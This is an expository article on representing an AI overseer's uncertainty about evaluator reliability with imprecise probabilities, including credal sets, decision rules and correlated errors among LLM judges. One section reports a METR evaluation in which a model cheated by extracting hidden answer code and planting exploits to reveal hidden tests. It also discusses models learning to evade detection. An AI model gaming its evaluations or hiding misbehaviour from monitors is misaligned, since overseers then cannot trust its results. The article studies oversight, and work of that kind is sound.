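# Representing an overseer's ignorance about evaluator reliability with imprecise probabilities

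## The overseer's problem and the basic terms

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. The standard Bayesian account of belief gives every proposition one number between 0 and 1 and revises that number as evidence comes in. Doubts that evidence always supports one number go back at least to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that declining to name a definite probability is a sober response to thin evidence. The field's name became popular largely through a 1991 book by Peter Walley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief. Statisticians, engineers and economists use such models.

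Evidence can be thin in this way when people supervise capable AI systems. The overseer (economists would say the principal) is the person or institution that decides whether to accept an AI system's work, for example a software company deciding whether to merge code that an AI agent wrote. The overseer rarely has the time or skill to check everything itself, so it relies on evaluators, meaning any person, model or test that reports on the quality or safety of the work.

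Two numbers describe an evaluator that can only pass or fail work. Its true-pass rate is the probability that it passes good work, and its false-pass rate, f, is the probability that it passes bad work. An overseer who knew both rates and how often the system submits bad work would have an ordinary decision problem, but the overseer is mainly uncertain about f.

To measure f, the overseer has to collect work it knows is bad and count how much of it the evaluator passes. This is tedious but feasible when the overseer understands the work better than the system does. When the system is more capable, the overseer may not be able to tell which pieces are bad, and the pieces that fool the evaluator are likely to fool the overseer too. Also, if nine pieces in ten are good, a hundred pieces of known quality give ninety trials of the true-pass rate and only ten of f. These measurements go out of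 date, because the next model will make different mistakes.

Some work also lacks an agreed standard of success. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most AI benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, while people in real workplaces may disagree about the quality of a job even after it is finished. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had the same difficulty. It published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR had added open-ended tasks, some of which its staff had to score by hand, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.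 The grading result would matter to anyone hoping to use a model as the evaluator, but it comes from a second-hand news report and METR has only a few tasks of this sort.

### An assessor that would not commit to one number

A few months earlier, in June, METR (2026) reported a case in which the measurement itself failed. It had tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

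The time horizon then depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-run trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. An assessor with other evidence can therefore decline to give a number and still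 say something useful.

The three figures come from applying different scoring conventions to one batch of runs, and METR did not offer them as a set of probability distributions. But the case does show that a model can get a false pass on an automatic test by stealing the expected answer instead of doing the work. The test's error rate then depends on what the model tries.

METR took some comfort from having caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving so overtly, because this suggested that worse tendencies would also be detected. If future models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might worry more, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A clean report is therefore compatible with either a well-behaved model and a low f or a badly behaved model and a high f. METR added that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which is the case, because that requires deep access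 to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post under a non-disclosure agreement. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Risk and ambiguity

An overseer who knows that f is 10% still faces uncertainty but can attach trustworthy odds to it. Decision theorists call this risk. An overseer who doesn't know f faces ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, in which the decision maker has no single probability distribution for the outcome, or none that they trust.

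The best-known illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of two urns, each holding a hundred balls. One urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black. The other also holds only red and black balls, but in an undisclosed proportion. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black.

In the Ellsberg paradox, each preference seems reasonable on its own, but no single probability is consistent with both. Suppose you maximise expected winnings and think a ball from the second urn is red with probability p. If you prefer the first urn to bet on red, p must be below 1/2. If you also prefer it to bet on black, 1 − p must be below 1/2, so p must be above 1/2.

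What the pattern shows about real people is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), it is robust among many experimental subjects but far from universal, and some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually suppose. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) offer a deflationary explanation. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet probably has some advantage over you, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn. A model with precise probabilities and a possibly crooked opponent can then produce the same choices. The suspicion is plausible for an overseer, since GPT-5.6 Sol searched for the hidden tests.

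Ambiguity also takes different forms. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose 1982 theory of "unreliable probabilities" appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined someone forecasting three tennis matches. In match A, the forecaster knows the players well and they are evenly matched. In match B, the forecaster has never heard of either player. In match C, the forecaster knows that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. The forecaster might give a probability of 50% for all three matches, and that single number would not show how the cases differ. An evaluator with a long test record resembles match A, and an untested one resembles match B. Match C resembles an evaluator that works very well unless the system has found its blind spot, and hardly works at all if it has.

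### Credal sets, lower expectations and the maxmin rule

A credal set (the term is Levi's) keeps the distinctions that a single number loses. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions, none of which the decision maker singles out as the right one. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its limiting cases, so for any bet with bounded payoffs, one member of the set gives the lowest expected payoff and one gives the highest.

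Ellsberg had a second version of his problem that suits the overseer better than the two urns do, because the bettor knows some of the numbers. In this version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. If b stands for the probability of drawing blue, the credal set contains one distribution for every value of b from 0 to 2/3:

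p(red) = 1/3
p(blue) = b, and p(yellow) = 2/3 − b

The lower expectation of an option is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest. For a bet that pays 1 if the marble is blue and nothing otherwise:

lower expectation = 0, when b = 0
upper expectation = 2/3, when b = 2/3

The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose lower expectation is highest. Offered the bet on blue or a similar bet on red, a person who follows the rule compares:

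lower expectation of the bet on red = 1/3
lower expectation of the bet on blue = 0

and takes red. Now change the bets, so that one pays on any colour except blue and the other on any colour except red. The first has an expected value of 1 − b, which can fall to 1/3. The second is worth 2/3 whatever b is, so the rule favours it. Red over blue, and then "not red" over "not blue", is the pattern that many of Ellsberg's subjects display and that no single distribution can produce.

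Lower expectations have to be calculated from the distributions themselves, because the separate intervals omit how the probabilities are related. Blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. Adding the two lower limits would give a bet on "blue or yellow" a lower expectation of 0. The correct value is 2/3, because the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set.

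Convexity is the least well-supported part of the definition. Levi thought a credal set represents a conflict between rival distributions, and that every weighted average of them is a possible resolution that shouldn't be ruled out in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reasons for favouring these averages were never very clear. Averaging can also make two variables dependent even when every rival distribution treats them as independent. With one evaluator, averaging does no harm, because an option's expected value changes linearly as the weights shift, so the worst and best values still come from the original distributions. But with two evaluators, averaging distributions that each treat the evaluators' errors as independent may make those errors correlated.

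### The acceptance example

Suppose that 90% of the work an AI system submits is good. One evaluator examines each piece, passing good work 95% of the time and bad work at an unknown rate f. For the overseer, accepting a good piece is worth 1, accepting a bad piece is worth −100, and declining a piece is worth 0. These values roughly fit a company whose system saves it an hour with each good piece of code and loses it a hundred hours with each bad one. Declining is also the overseer's fallback, meaning what it does when it chooses not to rely on the evaluator.

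The policy to assess is "accept if passed". Each submitted piece ends in one of four ways.

| Work | Verdict | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 1 | 0.855 |
| Good | Fail | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Pass | 0.1 × f | −100 | −10f |
| Bad | Fail | 0.1 × (1 − f) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value per submitted piece is the sum of the last column:

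value of "accept if passed" = 0.855 − 10f

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, f = 0.0855. If the evaluator passes fewer than about 8.6% of bad pieces, the overseer gains on average by trusting it. Above that rate the overseer would do better to decline everything.

Now stipulate that all the overseer can say about f is that it lies between 0 and 1/6, a range of the sort that a short track record might leave. The credal set then contains one distribution for each value of f in that range, and the extremes are:

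lower expectation = 0.855 − 10 × 1/6 = −0.81
upper expectation = 0.855 − 10 × 0 = 0.855

Under some members of the set, the policy's expected value is close to the 0.9 per piece that a flawless evaluator would bring in. Under others it is negative, so the sign is undetermined. An overseer who picked the midpoint, f = 1/12, would get an expected value of about 0.02 and accept, but a slightly different guess would reverse that decision.

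Even at its worst, the evaluator is useful. Accepting every piece unchecked would be worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and the evaluator removes most of that loss. Treating the true-pass rate as known makes little difference here, since moving it from 90% to 100% changes the value of the policy by 0.09, whereas moving f across its range changes it by 1.67. f matters so much because accepting bad work does so much harm. If the overseer lost 50 instead of 100 by accepting bad work, "accept if passed" would have a small positive value even at f = 1/6, and the overseer could accept passed work without knowing anything more about the evaluator.

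At a cost of 100, an overseer using the maxmin rule compares −0.81 for accepting what the evaluator passes with 0 for the fallback, and declines. Other rules, such as minimising the largest possible regret, may lead to a different decision. If f is in fact 0, declining gives up 0.855 on every piece submitted. The maxmin decision depends only on the upper bound on f. Evidence that lowered this bound from 1/6 to just below 0.0855 would lead the overseer to accept, but raising the lower bound alone would not change the decision.

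## Whether ignorance about an evaluator calls for more than one distribution

The range from 0 to 1/6 in the acceptance example was assumed. An overseer could instead put one probability distribution over f, take the average and act on it, as a standard Bayesian would. The case for keeping a set of distributions rests on three premises. The first is that evidence constrains f without determining its value. The second is that reasonable prior distributions, which fill in what the evidence leaves open, lead to different decisions about the same work. The third is that choosing among those priors adds information the overseer doesn't have.

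### Ten catches and three priors

Suppose the overseer tests the evaluator on ten pieces of work that the overseer knows are bad, and the evaluator catches all ten. If each piece has the same independent chance f of getting through, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^10. This is about 41% at the break-even rate of 0.0855 and 16% at f = 1/6, so an evaluator that the overseer would be wrong to trust could easily have a clean record. At f = 1/2 the probability is only about one in a thousand. Nobody in this debate disputes that the result is strong evidence against the evaluator being very bad but doesn't settle whether to trust it.

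To get a distribution over f, the overseer has to start from a prior, meaning the distribution it held before the test. Statisticians often use the beta family, because a Beta(a, b) prior works as if the overseer had already seen a misses and b catches. After n catches and no misses:

mean f = a / (a + b + n)

| Prior | What it assumes | Mean f after ten catches | Value of "accept if passed" | Catches needed before accepting |
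|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys', Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Extreme rates are likelier than middling ones | 1/22 | +0.40 | 5 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | All rates are equally likely | 1/12 | +0.02 | 10 |
| Beta(2, 2) | Middling rates are likelier than extreme ones | 1/7 | −0.57 | 20 |

All three priors have a mean f of 1/2, and none is unusual. But after the same test, two of these overseers accept the passed work and the third declines it. They would agree after twenty catches, if the overseer could find that many pieces of known bad work.

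Jake Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that no single distribution can express complete agnosticism about a continuous quantity. This includes the uniform prior, an obvious choice because it seems to assume the least. If you know nothing about X within its range, you shouldn't favour one interval over another of the same length. But you then also know nothing about 1/X, and a distribution that is uniform over X is not uniform over 1/X.

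On average, an evaluator lets through one in every 1/f bad pieces. Suppose that before any test the overseer knew only that f was between 1% and 50%, so that 1/f was between 2 and 100. Spreading the probability evenly over f gives a mean f of 0.255 and a value of −1.70. Spreading it evenly over 1/f gives a mean f of 0.040 and a value of +0.46. The precise Bayesian can reply that Harold Jeffreys designed his prior so that switching scales makes no difference, but this is a mathematical property of the prior and not evidence about the evaluator.

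The set of all distributions over the range treats both scales alike, but an overseer that starts from complete ignorance in this sense can't learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if the prior probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after the evidence. A usable set has to leave some priors out, and a critic can ask why the overseer may draw the line at 1/6 rather than 1/5 if it may not pick a single prior.

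In the acceptance example, the decision is less sensitive to the set's upper limit than to the choice of a precise estimate. Moving the upper limit from 1/6 to 1/5 doesn't change the maxmin decision, but moving a precise estimate from 0.083 to 0.086 reverses the Bayesian one. If the upper limit were near 0.0855, however, the maxmin decision would be just as sensitive. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton makes the intuitive case for imprecision with a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, and he argues that once they accept some imprecision, they can only disagree about how much.

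As with the tennis matches, a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose a second evaluator has missed 99 of 1,198 bad pieces. With a uniform prior, its mean f is 100/1,200, or 1/12, the same as for the evaluator with ten catches. Precise Bayesians answer that the two distributions differ in resilience, meaning how far new evidence would move them. One more miss would raise the first estimate from 0.083 to 0.154, but the second only to 0.084. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect what the overseer should do today. Anyone who thinks the overseer should already be warier of the barely tested evaluator needs something other than expected value.

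### When every hypothesis is wrong

A separate argument for using sets of distributions starts from non-realizability, which means that no hypothesis the overseer can consider describes the world exactly. The three priors above all assume that one fixed f applies to all bad work. If the system learns which bad pieces get through, f is no longer fixed, and further testing makes the overseer more confident in a single value when no single value is correct. The overseer can add hypotheses in which f changes, but a capable system's behaviour may depend on more than the overseer can write down.

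Weatherson (2015) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Gordon Belot that a precise Bayesian has to be certain in advance of getting certain problems right, even though no rational method of forming beliefs seems likely to get them right. Weatherson thinks this is a good objection to precise Bayesians and that it doesn't neatly extend to imprecise ones. But using a set of distributions doesn't automatically solve the problem, because if every distribution in the overseer's set assumes a fixed f, they are all wrong in the same way. Infra-Bayesian theory is a formal attempt to deal with this problem.

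### Why one number is enough for one choice

A Bayesian would first point out that the expected value of "accept if passed" depends only on the mean of f, because the value changes linearly with f. Two distributions with the same mean therefore lead to the same decision, and in a one-shot choice the overseer can ignore everything else about them. An overseer that starts with a credal set and assigns a probability to each member can average the members into one distribution. If it acts on that average, it no longer needs the set.

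The rest of the distribution matters once the overseer can run more tests. With a uniform prior and ten catches, accepting is worth 0.022 per submitted piece. The evaluator would miss an eleventh bad piece with probability 1/12, and the overseer would then switch to declining. If the evaluator caught it, accepting would be worth 0.086. The test therefore raises the expected value to 11/12 × 0.086, about 0.079, a gain of 0.057 on every later piece. A precise Bayesian can therefore decide to test more before relying on the evaluator, without using a set of distributions. The gain depends on the prior, though. With Jeffreys' prior the same test is worth 0.018 per piece, and with Beta(2, 2) it is worth nothing on its own, because one more catch wouldn't change the decision.

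### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, goes further and argues that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities. He starts with a case where precision seems absurd. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga agrees that an interval such as 10% to 80% is a natural answer to how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, but he objects that nobody can say how a rational person with such an interval should act.

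He offers two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other. You know that both are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you value each dollar equally. If p is the probability of H:

| Choice | H true | H false | Expected value | Range for p from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | +15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B only | +15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
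| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person with a precise probability likes bet A if p is below 60% and bet B if p is above 40%, so they always take at least one. For a person with an interval, each bet looks good under some distributions and bad under others. Many choice rules allow this person to refuse A and then refuse B, forgoing the sure gain of 5 from taking both. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets.

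An overseer could face the same choice. Let H be "the evaluator has a serious blind spot". Relying on the evaluator loses 10 if H is true and gains 15 if it is false. A warranty costs 10 and pays 25 if H is true. An overseer who considers the two offers separately may turn both down, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

Elga considers several ways out. You could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but then you should value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which brings back the precision that the interval was meant to avoid. You could also narrow your interval to between 60% and 80% because you refused bet A, and then accept B. But you would then be changing your opinion about H without new evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain by choosing to wear a poncho.

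Planning over the whole sequence works better, at least for the maxmin rule. If you have refused A, the expected value of accepting B could be as low as −7.5, so you refuse B and end with 0. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, whereas the expected value of refusing it could be as low as −5, so you accept B. At the first choice, you can foresee that accepting A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so you accept A and then B. You don't have to bind yourself to this plan, because the rule favours each step when you reach it.

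Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defend the maxmin rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Chandler also points out that the value of the first bet depends on what you expect to do about the second. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the rule escapes his criticism, but objected that someone who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

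This defence requires the overseer to know that bet B is coming. Elga's argument makes the same assumption, so the defence answers him, but real overseers often don't know which bets they will be offered later. Someone might offer the warranty months after the overseer decided not to rely on the evaluator. A maxmin overseer would then refuse both bets in turn. A precise Bayesian isn't guaranteed the 5 either, because with p at 70% they would refuse A, accept B and risk losing 10.

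Another reply makes B optional on its own but compulsory after you have refused A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, B offers her exactly what it would have offered if A had never existed, and her beliefs about H are the same, so he thinks refusing B can't be irrational in one case and fine in the other. He also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

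The arithmetic supports Elga. Once Sally refuses A, she can no longer get the sure 5, and accepting B would then bring either a gain of 15 or a loss of 10. A rule that takes past choices into account can't recover the sure 5. If she made a mistake, it was refusing A without considering B. An overseer should therefore decide on linked offers together whenever it can foresee them.

Some philosophers reject Elga's main premise instead. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that his assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules that permit refusing both bets. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, John Roberts (2013) argues that the problem goes away if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness.

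The bets are a kind of money-pump argument. Such arguments are meant to show that a person who violates some axiom of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Johan Gustafsson (2022) argues that they can defend every axiom. Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, reply that avoiding losses gives very little guidance about what to believe. They say it requires, at most, behaving in a way that you could explain after the fact with some prior, and you can do that while reasoning with a set of distributions.

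Elga denies that a set of distributions can guide rational action, a further premise that the case for sets needs. He doesn't outright deny any of the three premises about evidence and priors. He explicitly allows that more than one precise distribution may be rational on the same evidence, so the three overseers in the table could all be reasonable, provided that each has only one prior.

### Soares against maxmin

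In the LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares (2014) accepts that people's probabilities are imprecise. He advises them to widen their error bars, expect surprises and often gather more information. But he denies that not knowing the right probability is a reason to make decisions differently than under any other uncertainty.

He argues that the maxmin rule isn't even cautious. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing you $1,000 and a 1% chance of paying enough (over $99,200) to raise its expected value above $2. A maxmin player assumes the worse box, maximises expected value within it and so opens drawer A.

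The acceptance example has the same feature. If testing lowered the upper limit on f to 0.08, a maxmin overseer would accept passed work for a lower expectation of 0.055 per piece, even though nearly 1% of accepted pieces might each bring a loss of 100. The rule uses the worst case for f but takes ordinary expectations over everything else.

Soares would put caution into the utilities instead. If accepting bad work is more harmful than the overseer has allowed, the overseer should assign it a larger loss. With a uniform prior and ten catches, raising the loss from 100 to 103 is enough to make the overseer decline. This is good advice about risk, but the three overseers already agree on the losses and disagree about f.

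In another of his examples, a tennis match is over and a trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. You might think your probability that she won should be either 0 or 1, without knowing which. A maxmin bettor would then refuse a bet at billion-to-one odds, even if they could choose which player to back. They could avoid this by tossing a coin to choose the player, which gives them a 50% chance of winning under every distribution. Even so, the example shows how badly maxmin can perform with a very wide set of distributions.

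Soares's underlying objection is that maxmin assumes the world will always resolve your ignorance against you, however favorable past outcomes have been. When there is an adversary, he is happy to be as paranoid as the evidence warrants. This weakens his case for AI oversight, where a system like GPT-5.6 Sol may look for an evaluator's weaknesses. He would still want the overseer to estimate how likely the system is to do this. He also allows that maxmin can be a useful heuristic for people, because they are overconfident.

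### DiGiovanni's defence of imprecise beliefs

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, accepts all three premises but thinks Soares's advice overlooks the difference between being uncertain and suspending judgement. You can widen your error bars and expect to change your mind while still having a definite view about which option is better. A small piece of evidence for one option should tip the balance if you thought the two were exactly equally good, but it may not if you have suspended judgement. An eleventh catch raises the value of accepting under all three priors, to +0.44, +0.09 and −0.48, but accepting is still the better choice under only the first two.

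DiGiovanni starts from a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. After ten catches, this rule permits the overseer to accept or decline, so the overseer can decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to expose users to harm. DiGiovanni doesn't recommend maxmin, so Soares's objections to it don't refute most of his position. One objection to maximality is that it permits too much. DiGiovanni replies that everyday aims usually give clear answers, and that a counterintuitive decision rule is no reason to change one's beliefs.

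Critics also say that the overseer must find some priors more plausible than others, so it should weight them and take the average. DiGiovanni answers that the weights are often as hard to settle as the priors. An equal-weighted average of the three values in the table is −0.05, so the overseer declines. A careful Bayesian would instead assign equal weights before the test and update them on the result. This gives +0.17, because the update favors Jeffreys' prior, which gave ten catches the highest probability of the three. That procedure is principled, but its result still depends on which priors the overseer listed.

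The best empirical argument for precision is that skilled forecasters' precise probabilities on geopolitical questions do much better than chance. DiGiovanni grants this but doubts that it carries over to unfamiliar subjects, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. If an overseer's evaluator resembles others with long track records, those records are a good reason to choose one prior over another, and the premise that the choice adds unsupported information fails. The records help much less with a new system whose mistakes nobody has seen before.

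## Unreliable evaluators, correlated errors and what the set is a set of

An overseer who distrusts one evaluator will often add others and plan for "the worst case over evaluators". People use this phrase for three different quantities:

- The lowest panel score is the smallest of the scores that several evaluators give to one piece of work.
- The lower expectation over error rates is the −0.81 of the acceptance example, where only one evaluator's f varies.
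- The lower expectation over dependence is the smallest expected value as the overseer also varies how far the evaluators' errors coincide.

Only the two lower expectations involve a credal set. Each member of that set is a joint probability distribution over the quality of the work and all the verdicts. A panel of evaluators provides only reports, and the lowest report can be high even when the lower expectation is low.

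Suppose one model, prompted in three ways, scores a piece of code 97, 98 and 99 out of 100, and the overseer counts 90 or more as a pass. The lowest score is 97, but if the three prompts always pass and fail the same work, the overseer in effect has one evaluator, whose f could be anywhere from 0 to 1/6. At f = 1/6, 1.9% of passed pieces are bad, and accepting a passed piece is worth −0.93 on average. The overseer breaks even when one accepted piece in 101, or about 1%, is bad.

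Real panels can also be unanimous and wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the 29 may not be clear errors, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

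The lowest score may also just come from the strictest judge. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had three models score identical answers to financial retrieval questions, and the scores were 78.2, 50.6 and 49.4. The spread doesn't show which judge is right. Requiring every evaluator to pass the work also produces more false alarms.

### Two evaluators whose errors may coincide

Add a second evaluator to the acceptance example. Evaluators A and B each pass good work 95% of the time and bad work at a rate between 0 and 1/6, and the overseer accepts a piece only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, both pass a good piece with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and a bad piece with probability at most 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36:

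lowest value = 0.9 × 0.9025 − 10 × 1/36 = +0.53

A maxmin overseer, who would decline with one evaluator, now accepts. But the separate error rates don't imply independence. All they establish about the probability that both pass is a pair of limits, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If A passes with probability a and B with probability b:

largest probability that both pass = the smaller of a and b
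smallest probability that both pass = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The probability that both evaluators pass a bad piece of work can therefore be as high as 1/6, if they miss exactly the same bad pieces. The probability that both pass a good piece can be as low as 0.90, if they never wrongly reject the same one.

| Evaluators | Both (or the only one) pass good work | Highest rate of passing bad work | Lowest value |
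|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.95 | 1/6 | −0.81 |
| A and B, independent errors | 0.9025 | 1/36 | +0.53 |
| A and B, dependence unknown | at least 0.90 | 1/6 | −0.86 |

When the dependence between their errors is unknown, two evaluators have a lower worst-case value than one. In the worst case, B catches nothing that A missed and rejects another 5% of the good work. This assumes that their errors coincide perfectly on bad work and never on good work, but the value would still be −0.81 if the wrongful rejections coincided too. Almost all of the damage comes from shared false passes, which are common-mode errors and can't be found by comparing the evaluators.

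### Assuming something weaker than full independence

The overseer may have reason to think that the evaluators work separately but not know either one's error rate. Imprecise probability has several ways to express this. Here they apply to verdicts on bad work, because across all work two competent evaluators will often agree just by tracking quality.

Under strong independence, the credal set is built from precise distributions that each treat the errors as independent, and its other members are averages of these. If you average a distribution in which both evaluators have f = 0 with one in which both have f = 1/6, each evaluator has a false-pass rate of 1/12, but both pass a bad piece with probability 1/72, twice what independence would give. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) therefore requires independence only of the set's extreme points,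 the members that aren't averages of others.

Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition than strong independence. A's verdict is epistemically irrelevant to B's if learning A's verdict doesn't change the overseer's set of probabilities for B's verdict. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) write in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* that strong independence suits someone who thinks there is one correct distribution but doesn't know which, and that irrelevance better fits beliefs that are imprecise in themselves.

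In the two-evaluator case, both conditions keep the joint false-pass rate at or below 1/36, so the lowest value is +0.53 under either. They differ on other questions, such as how often a bad piece would go to human review if the overseer paid for one whenever A and B disagreed. The highest chance of this is 10/36 under strong independence and 11/36 if A's verdict is merely irrelevant to B's. The 11/36 figure comes from a distribution in which B passes none of the bad pieces that A passes and a sixth of those that A fails.

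The same distribution shows that irrelevance can hold in only one direction. If we learn that B failed a bad piece, the chance that A passed it rises from 1/6 (about 17%) to 6/31 (about 19%), so B's verdict is not irrelevant to A's.

Neither condition allows for a serious shared blind spot. If a bad piece gets past A by exploiting a weakness that B also has, B's chance of passing it may be close to 1. An overseer who thinks this could happen can't assume either condition and has to find out how much the errors overlap.

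### How many judges a panel is worth

Researchers often summarise overlap as an effective panel size. This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. For n equally reliable judges whose errors have an average correlation r:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r. In Kohli's panel of nine, r was 0.39, so the effective size was 2.2, and even a very large panel of similar models could not have an effective size above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%.

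Newer and more accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective size of about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, giving an effective size of 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since frontier models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

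If both evaluators in the acceptance example have f = 1/6, a correlation r between their false passes gives:

joint false-pass rate = f² + r × f × (1 − f)

| Correlation | Where a similar figure occurs | Joint false-pass rate | Value of "accept if both pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 2.8% | +0.53 |
| 0.21 | Ten small-model judges, Hossain and colleagues | 5.7% | +0.24 |
| 0.39 | Nine judges, Kohli | 8.2% | −0.01 |
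| 0.56 | Three frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues | 10.6% | −0.25 |
| 1 | Identical errors | 16.7% | −0.86 |

The values assume that both evaluators pass 90% of good work. The maxmin decision changes at a correlation of about 0.38, well within the range these studies found. The comparison is rough, because the studies counted errors of every kind on benchmark items, while the overseer needs the correlation of false passes on bad work from one system.

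The effective size of a panel also depends on what it is measured against. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference tasks. Each item had labels from 100 people. The panel matched the full spread of those labels as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per item would on the three tasks. Measured by how varied the models' errors were, the same panels were equivalent to 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people. Counting only right and wrong answers gave about two effective votes on each task.

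More models of the same sort would barely have helped. Li and colleagues extrapolated the first measure to an unlimited panel and got 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, so 32 judges had already reached at least 94% of the limit. Averaging all 32 left 34% to 44% of the variance in their errors. Averaging a different panel of 32 left 57% on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

Choosing the panel's members more carefully helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with weaker models. This raised the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, though, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

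A panel with an effective size of 3.5 may be less safe than three or four independent judges. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on a fifth of their items, choosing cases where judges that tend to favour a response because of its position had already backed the other answer. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the panel's most widely supported decisions were now right only 79% of the time. The errors had become concentrated in one group of judges, which an average correlation doesn't show.

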